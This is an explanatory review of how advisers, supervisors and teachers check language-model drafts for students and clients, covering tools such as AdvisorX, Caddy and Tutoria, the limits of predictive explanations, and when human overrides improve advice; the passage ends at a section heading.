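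Checking whether the reasons were true did not identify the bad advice. Across all 20 models, whether an explanation named a true reason was no better than guessing at predicting whether acting on it would get the request approved (an area under the ROC curve of 0.49). Language models acting as judges gave 84–89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. When Arunkumar instead asked the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, its ratings separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly (0.97). An adviser could ask the same question, although the study did not test human reviewers.

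The simplest remedy was to ask the models for every rule behind the refusal. Among the 14 open models that had started below 90%, this raised results by 14 to 61 percentage points, but it also made the texts longer. The gain was this large partly because the original prompt asked for a short note for an audit log, which encouraged the models to be selective. The rules were also simplified and the applicants were artificial combinations of facts, so the percentages do not measure how often real students get bad advice. In 70% of the simulated student aid refusals with several reasons, facts that the applicant could not change, such as citizenship, were enough to rule out approval, and a useful draft would have to include this.

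### Why a predictor need not be a cause

A program can test advice about a grant by applying the rules to the corrected application. It can't test advice about Lena's statistics grade this way, because rerunning the predictive model with more logins only shows how her prediction would change, not whether her grade would.

Imagine a course with 200 students, half of whom have full-time jobs. In this example, having a job lowers a student's chance of passing and logging in has no effect at all:

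| | Log in rarely | Log in often |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time job | 40 of 80 pass (50%) | 10 of 20 pass (50%) |
| No full-time job | 16 of 20 pass (80%) | 64 of 80 pass (80%) |
| **All students** | **56 of 100 pass (56%)** | **74 of 100 pass (74%)** |

Students who log in frequently are 18 percentage points more likely to pass. A model without data about jobs will predict better if it uses logins, and SHAP will correctly show that few logins lowered a student's prediction. But within each row, where students have the same job status, frequent and infrequent users pass at the same rate. Advising a student with a full-time job to log in three times a week would therefore be consistent with the prediction but wouldn't help the student pass.

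Causation can also run the other way, because a student who has fallen hopelessly behind may stop logging in. In a real course, logging in probably helps somewhat, since the materials are online, but the correlation alone does not show how much.

Education researchers have argued for years that a ranking of important inputs does not show where to intervene. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) cites Gašević and colleagues, who made this argument in 2016. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Explanations for Personalized Student Learning* (2023) proposes estimating which inputs are causes and then looking for counterfactuals only among those. Estimating causes from existing records generally requires assumptions about what the records leave out, such as Lena's working hours.

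Many predictors would be useless as advice even if they were causes. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) concludes that most of the predictors it identified are hard or impossible to change directly. An education expert in *Lost in Translation* (2022) warned that explaining a risk through traits such as demographics can distract from behaviour a student could change.

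Advice can also improve the predicted outcome while working against the student's plans. *Showing Academic Performance Predictions during Term Planning* (2021) describes iCoRA, a course-planning tool that displays SHAP contributions so that students can act on them. Its designers mention taking fewer or easier courses to reduce the risk of bad grades. That may well work, but a student who avoids a statistics course she needs for her degree would only postpone the problem.

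The adviser may know facts that show whether the recommendation is right. If Lena mentioned last week that she had started a job, the adviser can see why she rarely logs in and why Thursday afternoon doesn't suit her. According to *AdvisorX*, the study of a drafting tool for advisers, giving a model university policies and the student's academic record addresses only the informational side of advising. An adviser who has never met Lena can catch these errors only by asking her.

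### What readers prefer

Readers often like model-written explanations. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) showed 12 people with university teaching experience a dashboard for two simulated students. The dashboard had no explanations, explanations written by human teachers, or explanations written by Qwen 32B, a mid-sized language model. The participants preferred the model's text to the teachers' by 1.34 standard deviations for explanations of the students' skills and 0.95 for recommendations. These differences are large, but the sample was small and the researchers acknowledge flaws in the teachers' texts.

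The questionnaires measured satisfaction and trust. Nobody checked whether the texts matched the dashboard, so the result doesn't show whether they were faithful to it. A longer, more detailed explanation could get higher ratings in this comparison and still get a factor's direction wrong.

Experts, too, can rate a recommendation highly without any evidence that following it would help. In *User-centric Evaluation of GenAI Alignment and Recommendations based on Predictive Learning Analytics*, Ahmed, Kayaduman and colleagues gave ChatGPT the results of 136 studies that predicted student outcomes and asked for recommendations to students. Two evaluators gave median ratings of about 4 to 4.5 for accuracy, usefulness and practicality, but only about 2 to 3 for attention to diversity, inclusion and higher-order thinking. Accuracy here meant agreement with the studies, which reported correlations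 and so couldn't show whether the advice would work. ChatGPT also left out many factors when a study had a long list of them, and it often misinterpreted or avoided factors named without a description.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether well-written explanations helped readers with five tasks, such as judging how far off a forecast of household energy use was. Two language models stood in for the readers. The explanations did not improve their accuracy on any task but did make them more confident. A control experiment indicated that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, regardless of its content. When the forecasting model received unusual data, the explanations made its unreliable forecasts harder to recognise.

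## What jobs can the adviser do in the workflow?

Lena's adviser can correct a faulty draft only because the university's software holds each message until someone approves it. In other systems, the adviser writes the message and the model only makes suggestions, or the model answers by itself and the adviser sees only the cases it passes on. If the adviser is too busy to do anything, no message goes out in the first two systems, but in the third the model still answers the cases it doesn't pass on.

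| Adviser's role | Who starts | Who can stop a message | If the adviser does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every draft | Recipient, with a question, or software, with a flag | Adviser | The draft stays unsent |
| Editing drafts | Usually software, after a call or a flag | Adviser, if sending needs approval | The draft stays unsent or, if sending is automatic, goes out unedited |
| Writing with suggestions at hand | Recipient or adviser | Adviser | No message exists |
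| Choosing which cases a person handles | Adviser, manager or software | Adviser, in the chosen cases only | The default applies, which may be an automatic answer |
| Taking over escalated cases | Recipient or software | No one, before the handover | Earlier answers stand and the recipient waits |
| Setting rules, sources and prompts in advance | Recipient | The rules | Software keeps answering under the old rules |

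When an adviser who approves every draft is ill for a week, students wait, and a manager can see the unread drafts piling up. Students still get answers if the absent adviser's job is to set the rules, but nobody notices when a rule is out of date. Most systems combine several of these roles.

### Approving each draft

AdvisorX, the drafting tool for academic advisers that Jiang and colleagues built at Tufts University, is a clear example of the adviser approving drafts. Its first version was called AdvisingWise. Students write to it in a chat application, and it prepares an answer in three phases.

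In the first phase, the software prepares the question. It extracts academic details, such as the student's degree programme, and adds them to a stored profile. It also rewrites the message so that it makes sense without the earlier conversation, and filters out questions unrelated to advising. In the second phase, one component identifies missing information and another looks for it, in a loop. The software can search the university's documents, query a course database, search the web or ask the student. In the third phase, a language model writes the answer, and another component checks it for invented statements and missing citations.

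The adviser then receives a draft with four parts:

- a detailed answer with the key information highlighted
- a one-line summary, so that the adviser can sort drafts without reading each in full
- the sources, with page numbers or links
- if something is missing, a note that only the adviser sees

When an answer relies on the stored profile, the adviser also sees the date of that information. These aids would help with some of the errors in Lena's draft. For example, a cited page makes the financial aid rule quick to check. But the aids would not show that Lena works on Thursdays unless she had mentioned it in the chat.

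The adviser can edit the draft before pressing a button to copy it into the conversation. Some exchanges bypass the adviser, though, because the filter handles off-topic messages before any draft exists. If it misclassified a message about insomnia and missed classes as small talk, the adviser would have no draft to review.

### What eight advisers would hand over

Jiang and colleagues tested the tool with four staff and four faculty advisers from one computer science department, in interviews of about an hour. Each adviser reviewed drafts for the same four student questions, then rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to delegate such a question to the tool.

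| Student's question | Average willingness to delegate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| University documents contain the answer | 4.12 | 0.64 |
| No source contains the answer | 3.88 | 0.83 |
| The answer depends on the student's own record | 3.62 | 1.51 |
| The student might fail a course, and the answer combines several sources | 2.88 | 1.36 |

Most advisers thought the draft for the student at risk of failing was accurate. They still wanted to reply themselves, because the situation was urgent and the student needed a person. One would have asked what had gone wrong during the semester before explaining any procedures. Another thought a student should come in and talk whenever an answer needed several bullet points. The study can't separate the effect of the student's distress from that of the answer's complexity, because the question that involved distress also took the most piecing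 together to answer.

Advisers disliked hedged answers. Some marked a draft as incorrect because it contained words like "may", although the note beside it explained the uncertainty. When no source had the answer, most wanted the software to decline to answer, and one worried that students would misread an attempted answer. Yet advisers were more willing to delegate this question than all but one other, because the software openly stated its uncertainty. Advisers apparently minded a vague answer more than an admission that there was no answer. For a tool like this, the uncertainty probably belongs in the private note, so that the adviser knows what to look up. Deleting "may" from the student's version without checking could make the statement false.

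Half of the eight advisers said that using the tool had eased their concerns. Five rated its usefulness 4 out of 5, and the other three were neutral. One faculty adviser had said beforehand that a bot that was 99% accurate would be useless because of the other 1%, and another pointed out that a tool saves no work if every answer needs verifying. The accuracy ratings are weak evidence of how accurate the drafts were, because faculty advisers knew the university's detailed policies less well than staff did and could approve a wrong rule in good faith. The sample was also small enough that one adviser changing a rating from 2 to 4 would move an average by 0.25.

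### Editing a letter about one's own advice

An adviser who can edit the text has more control over it than one who can only approve or reject it, provided the adviser knows what it should contain. Debt advisers at the Money Advice Trust, a British charity, were well placed to know this. After a call, the charity sends the client a letter confirming the advice, and until now software has generated and sent these letters automatically. Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) describes two pilots in which a language model wrote more personal letters from the call transcript and the client's record. Twenty advisers took part in each pilot, assessing 191 letters in the first and 370 in the second.

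They judged 48.1% of the letters fit to send as they were. Another 44.6% needed an edit of less than two to three minutes, and 7.3% were unsuitable even with a quick edit. In the second pilot, 18.9% of the letters did not correctly repeat the adviser's advice, compared with 27.2% in the first. So even if every unsuitable letter had this fault, more than one letter in ten misreported the advice and was still judged usable or quick to fix.

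Advisers can fix a fault quickly only if they notice it. These advisers could check the letter against their own memory of the call, but a success coach opening a message to one of 1,200 students has no similar memory to rely on. The charity has not yet decided how much human oversight to keep when the letters go into regular use.

### Suggestions at the adviser's side

Some tools leave the writing or speaking to the adviser. *PeerCoPilot* is a chat assistant for peer providers, who draw on their own experience of mental illness or addiction to support others. Mo, Raman and colleagues (2025) developed it with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, which serves more than 10,000 people. During a session, the peer provider types in the client's situation and reads the suggestions, but the tool sends nothing to the client.

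Four modules contribute to each response. The first finds services in a database of more than 1,300 entries that peer providers have vetted. The second estimates which government benefits the client might get. It uses a language model only to extract facts such as age, income and savings, then calculates eligibility with formulas that the developers wrote from official rules. The third breaks the client's goals into steps, and the fourth proposes follow-up questions, such as whether the client has transport. These questions help because a missing fact may be one that only the client knows, and checking a finished draft cannot supply it.

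Fifteen peer providers and six service users took part in the evaluations. All nine providers in the on-site study were willing to use the tool, and eight found its information useful. The organisation's staff had verified 92% of the services the tool recommended, against 48% of those a general-purpose model recommended. The tool's usefulness depended on its database, though. In a health scenario, two experts rated its recommendations 4.5 out of 5 and the general model's 4.1. In a housing scenario, where the database had fewer entries, the tool scored 3.7 and the general model 4.4.

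A peer provider has less time to check the text than an adviser with a queue of drafts, because the client is present. The provider might read out a phone number seconds after seeing it. Since no one presses an approve button, the organisation has no simple record of which suggestions the provider passed on, altered or ignored.

*CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) studied a German tool that leaves counsellors to write their own replies to clients' emails. The tool shows panels beside the email with summaries, a diagram of the people in the client's life, hypotheses about their relationships and suggestions for the next step. For four weeks, 34 counsellors used it to correspond with trained students who played clients. The counsellors opened the suggestions and hypotheses most often, ahead of the panels that only summarised, but we can't tell from the log whether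 either changed a reply. Counsellors mostly opened the panels in the order they appeared on screen, so even an optional panel can influence what a counsellor looks at first. FeedbackWriter similarly suggests comments on student essays but leaves teaching assistants to write the feedback.

A tool of this kind can also do research for an expert. In a three-month experiment at England's Department for Education, regional officers asked a central team of specialists questions about policy guidance, and the specialists tried an assistant that searched the guidance. According to dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), an account by the contractor that helped to build it, the assistant could not handle questions that depended on local circumstances, but it could find the relevant passages of national guidance for a specialist who knew those circumstances.

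Staff can also stop consulting a tool that responds only when asked. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation of a chatbot for American caseworkers handling benefits such as Medicaid. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases, but use tended to decline over time.

### Taking over cases and setting the rules

In other systems, people see only some of the questions. ARGObot, a university chatbot that Jiang and colleagues compare with their own, answers students from the student handbook. If a student asks for a human, it emails an adviser to arrange an appointment. The student has to realise that the answer is inadequate, and has no reason to ask for a human if a wrong answer sounds confident.

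Software can make the handover instead. Careers Wales runs a chatbot for 16- to 18-year-olds that points them to web pages or, where appropriate, to human careers support. The official record, *Cari 16-18 Triage Chatbot*, says the chatbot's responses need no routine approval because it gives no personalised advice and makes no decisions. That reasoning holds only while the chatbot stays within those limits. A reply about which courses are open to someone with particular exam results may come close to personal advice.

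*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the British government's chatbot classifies what a user wants and chooses a type of response before answering. The software can prompt for a clearer question, block a harmful one, or offer another way forward when the user requests something the service does not provide, such as advice. Staff decided how to distinguish requests for information from requests for advice when they designed the categories, and they do not judge individual messages.

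Choosing sources is a similar judgement. In the German counselling tool, administrators at each counselling service select the functions, models, prompts and reference documents. During development, the team found that the model added people who were not in the client's life to the diagram when it was given counselling literature, so they removed the literature from that function. This one decision corrected every later diagram, though a bad decision would have affected just as many. Without it, counsellors would have had to find each invented person separately.

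### Caddy: a check before the adviser sees the answer

Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the British charity Citizens Advice, combines approval with live suggestions and splits the work between two people. A local group covering Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford in Greater Manchester built the first version. Trainee advisers there used to message a supervisor when a case was too difficult for them, and supervisors could not keep up.

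Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the new procedure. An adviser helping a client asks the software, Caddy, a question. Caddy searches approved sources, originally GOV.UK and the charity's own knowledge base, and drafts an answer with links. The draft goes to a supervisor, who approves or rejects it and can add comments. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client in their own words. If the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser sees only their comments, according to Caddy's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*.

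In Lena's case, a supervisor could have caught the mistake about financial aid, and the front-line adviser could have learned that she works on Thursdays. But the supervisor knows only what the adviser typed. If the adviser left out a fact that changes the client's entitlement, the supervisor may approve an answer that is correct for the question as typed but wrong for the client.

The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government unit that helped to develop Caddy, tested the tool in a randomised controlled trial. The unit's page *Caddy* reports that 80% of responses were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and that drafting and checking took about four minutes. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* says the results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy. Those advisers were more than twice as likely as a control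 group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. For this last figure, the Incubator's page makes the stronger claim that the problems were actually resolved.

The Incubator reports that Caddy halved response time, but accounts differ on the figures. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices, in which response times fell from 10 minutes to 4. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a copy of a Sky News report, reports instead that the average phone call fell from 8 minutes to 4. A shorter wait for a supervisor and a shorter phone call are different savings, and only the shorter call directly frees the phone line.

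Little else about the trial is public. By June 2026 the Incubator's publications list, *Insights*, included evaluation reports on two of its other tools, Extract and Consult, but only a blog post on Caddy. The published results do not show whether the trial randomised advisers, offices or calls, or how many approved answers later proved wrong. The 80% therefore measures supervisors' approval of the drafts, although Stanford Law School treats it as accuracy. A supervisor who approved drafts without reading them would raise the figure.

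### From "always" to "when needed"

The Incubator's earlier page describes Caddy's answers as "always reviewed" by advisers and supervisors. Its later page, *Building better frontline services* (2026), reports that more than 40 offices use Caddy and that it sends responses for human checks "when needed". The later page does not define when a check is needed, so the new wording might mean that supervisors still see every answer for a trainee, or that most answers now go straight to the adviser.

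Citizens Advice was already considering less review in March 2025. In *Building Caddy*, from SCVO, Scotland's membership body for charities, Stuart Pearson of the Greater Manchester group is asked whether the supervisor is an unnecessary step. He calls the supervisor a crucial safeguard but also mentions plans to automate responses that are consistently correct. According to Stanford Law School, the group was also exploring whether to let experienced advisers approve answers themselves, which some had asked to do in low-risk cases, and whether to use a bank of vetted answers that might need no supervisor.

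Self-approval gives the adviser a second job, because the person who wants a quick answer also decides whether the case is low-risk. Self-approval also affects the charity's accreditation to give immigration advice. Pearson explained that Caddy met the requirements because an accredited supervisor validated every response, and that reason would not apply to an answer no supervisor had checked.

### Should a person check everything?

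Jiang and colleagues argue that reviewing every answer is a poor use of advisers' attention, because people become less careful after a long run of sound drafts. They suggest letting the software answer routine factual questions directly and having advisers review only the cases where they want to step in. This could reduce advisers' reviewing considerably, since a study they cite by Shah and colleagues classed 40% of common advising questions as factual and answerable from university resources.

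Whether this reduces errors depends on how much more carefully advisers read the drafts that remain. Suppose a university gets 1,000 questions a month. Of these, 400 are routine, with 1% of drafts wrong, and 600 are harder, with 10% wrong. That makes 64 wrong drafts. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer corrects or stops.

| Arrangement | Wrong drafts sent |
|---|---|
| Advisers review all 1,000, with a catch rate of 50% | 32 |
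| Advisers review only the 600, still with a catch rate of 50% | 34 |
| Advisers review only the 600, with a catch rate of 60% | 28 |
| The same, but the software sends 30 harder questions down the routine route | 30 |

In this example, if the sorting is perfect, reviewing only the harder questions lets through fewer errors than reviewing everything at a 50% catch rate, provided advisers catch more than about 53% of the errors in the harder drafts. But if 5% of the routine drafts were wrong instead of 1%, reviewing everything at a 50% catch rate would let through 40 errors, and reviewing only the harder questions at 60% would let through 44. A university would need to know its own error rates before choosing, and it can't learn the rate for routine answers if nobody reads them.

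Selective review also moves part of the adviser's judgement into the routing rule. Someone decides what counts as routine, and software applies that decision to messages no adviser has seen. The wording of a question is a poor guide to how serious it is. Jiang and colleagues cite the advising theorist Burns Crookston, who observed that the problem a student presents is often a symptom of a deeper one.

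If Lena asks for the last day to drop statistics, a routing rule would probably classify the question as routine, and "Friday" would be a correct answer. An adviser who read the same message might notice her missed quizzes, ask what had happened and warn her about the financial aid she would lose.

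## What do advisers know that the model does not?

Lena's adviser could improve on a correct answer about the deadline because the adviser knew things about her that weren't in her question. But this knowledge helps only if the adviser uses it on the right drafts. An adviser who rewrites sound drafts as readily as faulty ones can leave students worse off than if nobody had read the drafts.

### When an override helps

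*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges who use risk scores, divides the influences on a decision into three. X is the recorded information, which both the algorithm and the judge can use. U is relevant information that only the judge has. ε is noise, such as tiredness or a striking detail that predicts nothing. The algorithm's prediction is f(X), and the judge's is g(X, U, ε). For Lena, X includes her missed quizzes and U includes her job on Thursdays. Noise might be the adviser's memory of another student who missed quizzes out of laziness.

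An adviser may also have a skill the system lacks, such as getting a reluctant student to talk. Review improves the advice if the adviser has information or skill that bears on what the student should do, and if the resulting overrides do more good than harm:

net gain = (wrong drafts overridden × average benefit) − (sound drafts overridden × average harm)

Suppose 100 drafts, each for a different student, recommend the Thursday review session. This is good advice for 80 of the students, but the other 20 have jobs or other commitments then. Assume that overriding a bad draft always produces good advice and overriding a good one always produces bad advice.

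| Adviser | Wrong drafts overridden | Sound drafts overridden | Students well advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Asks students about their week, overrides 20 | 15 | 5 | 90 |
| Goes by a hunch, overrides 20 | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Knows the students well, overrides only 2 | 2 | 0 | 82 |

The adviser who asks and the adviser with the hunch override drafts equally often, with opposite results. Under these assumptions, an adviser's overrides improve the advice overall only if more than half of them replace wrong drafts. If the adviser's replacement for a wrong draft is right only half the time, more than two-thirds of the overrides must replace wrong drafts.

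*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that overrides belong in cases where the data contain errors or the facts are unusual. Advisers at Georgia State University met both kinds of case. The data are wrong, for example, when a student's credits from another college are not yet in the system, and the facts are unusual when a student cannot walk far between classrooms.

### The Georgia State trial

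*Discretion in the Loop* analyses the university's part in a randomised trial of intensive advising at eleven US institutions. A predictive system generated the alerts, but advisers chose and worded their own advice, without drafts from a language model. The study is evidence of what advisers know, but it cannot show whether they would use that knowledge when given a finished draft.

The university randomly assigned 1,037 students who entered in 2016 to two groups. The 517 in the control group had ordinary advisers. The 520 in the treatment group had specially trained advisers who reviewed degree plans regularly and followed up early warnings. There were five of these advisers in all, and three at any one time. Software from EAB showed them, but not the students, a predicted level of support for each student. Over four years they held 5,269 meetings, wrote 1,888 comments and recorded what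 they did by choosing from a list of 20 actions.

After four years, students in the treatment group had a grade point average 0.16 higher and about six more credits. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. Because the university assigned students at random, the programme as a whole very probably caused these gains. But the programme combined alerts, training, plan reviews and smaller caseloads, so the trial does not show how much came from the advisers' judgement. To study the role of judgement, the researchers had to look within the treatment group, where the advice was not randomised.

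### Expertise when advice can change the outcome

Expertise is easier to test in predicting than in advising. If a doctor's forecasts contain information about patients' outcomes that is missing from the recorded data, the doctor knows something extra. The same test is not enough for an adviser, because a recommendation may change the outcome.

The researchers call an action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions. One adviser had a student whose health condition made long walks difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Let x be this student's recorded data and u the health condition. E(u) is how much the adviser's action raises the chance of a good outcome for a student with x and u.

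- **Effective:** E(u) > 0. The schedule helps this student.
- **Targeted:** the adviser is more likely to suggest it because of u. An adviser who gave every student the same schedule would fail this condition.
- **Heterogeneous:** E(u) > E(not u). The schedule helps this student more than it would help a student with the same record who can walk easily.

The researchers proved that it is impossible to establish all three from records of students' data, advisers' actions and outcomes. If students who received a piece of advice did well, the advice may have helped them, or advisers may have given it to students who would have done well anyway. Different mixtures of the two can produce identical records.

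They therefore tested whether the advice still predicts the outcome among students whose recorded data are nearly the same. This is a weaker test, which expertise requires but which does not prove it. Suppose Ana and Ben have matching records. An adviser drew up a degree plan with Ana but not with Ben, and Ana got better grades. For this pair and many others, the software decides at random, with equal odds, whether to swap the "plan" and "no plan" labels. It then measures how well the labels match the grades, and repeats this many times. If the real labels match better than almost all the shuffled ones, the advice contained information about the outcome or affected it.

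The researchers also looked for advice that was associated with bad outcomes. If advisers aim their help at students in trouble, that help will be associated with bad outcomes even when it works, just as hospital patients are less healthy than other people.

### What the advisers' records showed

After the researchers removed students with missing data, 424 students and 3,507 meetings remained. Five of the 20 actions passed the test:

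| Adviser's action | Outcome it predicted |
|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | Grade average of 3.5 or more that term |
| Telling the student to make an appointment | Grade average below 3.5 |
| Correcting the student's schedule | Grade average below 3.5 |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | Grade average below 3.5 |
| Recommending a schedule | Enrolling the next term |

These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, so the study estimates that two in three were "plausibly" expertly targeted. The estimate counts every instance of the five, including routine ones. Recommending a schedule was the default for most students, and a student who asks what to take next term probably intends to come back whatever the adviser says. But the test could easily miss expertise in actions that advisers rarely took. None of the actions in a student's first year predicted graduation after four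 years.

The researchers also had no access to the risk scores, so they used enrolment data, such as high school grades and test scores, to approximate the information an algorithm could have. Some of what counts here as the advisers' own knowledge would be ordinary data in a newer system that also receives logins and quiz results. The advisers' comments support this. Of the 166 reasons they gave for telling a student to make an appointment, 109 concerned low engagement, most often a missed appointment or none booked, which software can count. Only five concerned personal circumstances.

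Advisers' less common reasons are harder for a model to reproduce. One student was uncomfortable in a mathematics course and wanted to take it in the summer instead. The adviser agreed to a withdrawal because the student had taken summer classes before. Another student wanted a break from mathematics, but the adviser strongly encouraged taking it that autumn because the student needed the credits. A model with both transcripts could check the credits, but it would have the students' reasons only if someone had asked for them and written them down.

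The researchers accept that language models might collect some of this information by asking students, but doubt that students would tell software everything they tell someone they trust. That doubt is consistent with the Tufts advisers' reluctance to delegate a student who might fail. Advisers also differ in how much they find out. The published summary of *Discretion in the Loop* reports that advisers who used one style learned more about their students, and that this style was associated with higher graduation rates, although this does not show that the style caused them.

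Getting to know students takes time. Each adviser in the treatment group had about 150 students, half the university's usual 300. None of the other ten institutions in the trial had significant positive results, and many struggled to keep caseloads that low. A success coach with 1,200 students will know far less about each one and so have fewer good reasons to override a draft.

### Advisers with a grade predictor

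Researchers at ESPOL, a university in Ecuador, studied advisers who could see a prediction while they recommended courses. The prediction came from iCoRA, the course planner described earlier. According to ESPOL's *ICora*, the tool predicts a range of grades for a student and recalculates it as the student or adviser selects courses.

*Impressions and Strategies of Academic Advisors* (2023) found that advisers mostly kept to their usual strategies and based their recommendations largely on the student's past record. A grade predictor learns from the same record. The advisers may have interpreted it better than the tool did, or used it less consistently. The study examined how advisers chose courses, so it doesn't show which choices served students better.

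An adviser's view is useful partly because a tool of this kind predicts only grades. In the researchers' earlier study, *Showing Academic Performance Predictions during Term Planning*, students who saw predictions seemed at risk of focusing too much on maximising their predicted grades. An adviser can point out that a hard course is worth taking, even for a lower grade, if the student will need it later.

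Advisers may also keep to their habits because a tool does not fit their work. Kyte and colleagues (2023) found no measurable change in advising at a large US public university after it released a student success dashboard. After interviewing advisers, they attributed this largely to structural obstacles to using the software. An adviser who sets aside a prediction therefore does not necessarily have better information than the model.

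### Which case notes matter

A draft based on a long case record depends on the model finding the relevant parts. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a Canadian child welfare agency. Caseworkers there agree with each family on a plan of activities, such as learning to control anger, then write a note about every visit, call and email. The agency wanted to know why some cases stayed open so long.

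The researchers took 100 cases containing 6,031 notes. They had Llama 3.1, a small language model that ran on their own computers, summarise each note and say whether it showed work on a planned activity. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand, and two colleagues from the agency helped with the unclear ones. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement.

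| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked relevant | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Some of the model's mistakes came from missing background. It did not connect a hospital's initials or "Form 1", a mental health term, with an activity about mental health treatment. It interpreted "support system" in the everyday sense, so it accepted almost any mention of support. The researchers had also replaced people's names with labels. When an activity required a particular parent to do something, the model accepted a note about anyone doing it, while human readers could usually work out who was meant. A current model with a glossary and the real names would probably avoid many of these errors.

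Better software would not remove disagreements among the staff. One plan called for a mediator to help separated parents agree on custody. The parents were in such conflict that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them, which was not part of the job. The researchers' colleagues at the agency explained that a manager might call this irrelevant to the plan, while a caseworker might say it kept the family cooperating. A kappa below 1 here partly reflects staff disagreement about what is relevant to a plan.

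In the longest cases, the hand labels also showed fewer notes about planned activities as time went on, because new problems had made the plan outdated. For example, a parent under house arrest could no longer work on visits with a child. Moon and colleagues suggest that a model could help caseworkers notice this change across hundreds of notes, which is hard for a busy reader. But this model tended to mark irrelevant notes as relevant, which would make an outdated plan look as if it were still being followed.

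### When an adviser's knowledge misleads

Research on judges can test discretion more rigorously, because courts record whether a released defendant is arrested again or fails to appear. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 US judges who could override a risk score. Some did better than the algorithm, and these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which the researchers had to collect from case reports. The judges who did worse also used additional information, but they chose it badly. They jailed more defendants with out-of-state addresses, although an address was a poor predictor of whether someone would misbehave before trial.

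Inconsistency also makes decisions worse. In research by Kleinberg and colleagues that the review also covers, a model trained to imitate judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. The model had learned the judges' general policy without the variation from case to case.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes from earlier experiments and court data that people usually misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Such people would do worse than the adviser with the hunch, whose overrides fall on wrong drafts as often as they would by chance.

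The results from the courts on discretion are mixed. In the first randomised field trial of a risk score for judges, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score made about as many errors as those who did not. A comparison with judges' unaided decisions found that following the score's recommendations would have meant imposing cash bail unnecessarily often. Bail decisions also depend heavily on predicting one event, whereas an adviser has to choose among many kinds of help. So judges' poor record at predicting arrests does not show that advisers are poor at finding out why a student has stopped coming to class.

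Discretion can also affect groups differently. *Discretion in the Loop* cites research from Kentucky, where judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. It also cites studies of child welfare call screening, in which workers reduced racial disparities by adjusting how they responded to risk scores. An adviser who assumes that a student from a poor family should take an easier course is also acting on information the model doesn't have, and may harm the student.

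Even an unbiased adviser knows some subjects better than others. Lena's adviser may know the psychology department well but be unaware of a statistics course in sociology that fulfills the same requirement and has no Thursday classes. A model drafting from the whole course catalogue could suggest it. If the adviser deleted the suggestion because it was unfamiliar, the draft would lose its most useful line. An adviser who looked the course up could also recommend it to other students with jobs.

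## How often do reviewers change what the model wrote?

An adviser's knowledge improves a draft only if the adviser edits or discards it, and software can record both. The largest such record from education comes from Tutoria, a platform where a language model drafts comments on students' short written answers. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,349 drafts with the comments that 117 teachers then sent. The teachers sent 1,050 of the drafts (77.8%) unchanged.

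### What the teachers had already decided

In Tutoria, the teacher reads a student's answer and marks all or part of it as correct, partly correct or incorrect before clicking a button to generate feedback. The prompt contains the question, the answer and the teacher's mark, so the language model only has to explain the teacher's judgement. The drafts are also short, averaging 43 words. A success coach who opens a drafted message to an unfamiliar student has made no such judgement, and the same acceptance rate would be more worrying there.

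The 1,349 drafts include feedback on Brazilian high school students' answers about the periodic table and on computer science students' answers about topics such as algorithm analysis. Some drafts come from a controlled experiment with university instructors, who may have edited differently than they would for their own students. GPT-4 wrote the early drafts and DeepSeek-V3 the later ones. The study does not report separate acceptance rates for the settings or the models, and both models are old by late-2026 standards.

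### Half of the teachers never edited

Of the 117 teachers, 57 (48.7%) never changed a draft. Half of the teachers edited fewer than 6% of their drafts, a quarter edited more than 33%, and the most active tenth edited roughly two-thirds or more. The overall acceptance rate of 77.8% therefore describes few teachers well.

The 57 teachers who edited nothing, half of the total, had not necessarily stopped checking, because many teachers had few drafts to check. Teachers reviewed 11.5 drafts on average, with a standard deviation of 39.6, so a few heavy users supplied a large part of the data. A teacher who edits 22% of drafts, the overall rate, has a 47% chance of editing none of the first three. Some of the 57 would probably have edited drafts if they had used Tutoria for longer.

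### Teachers shortened the long drafts

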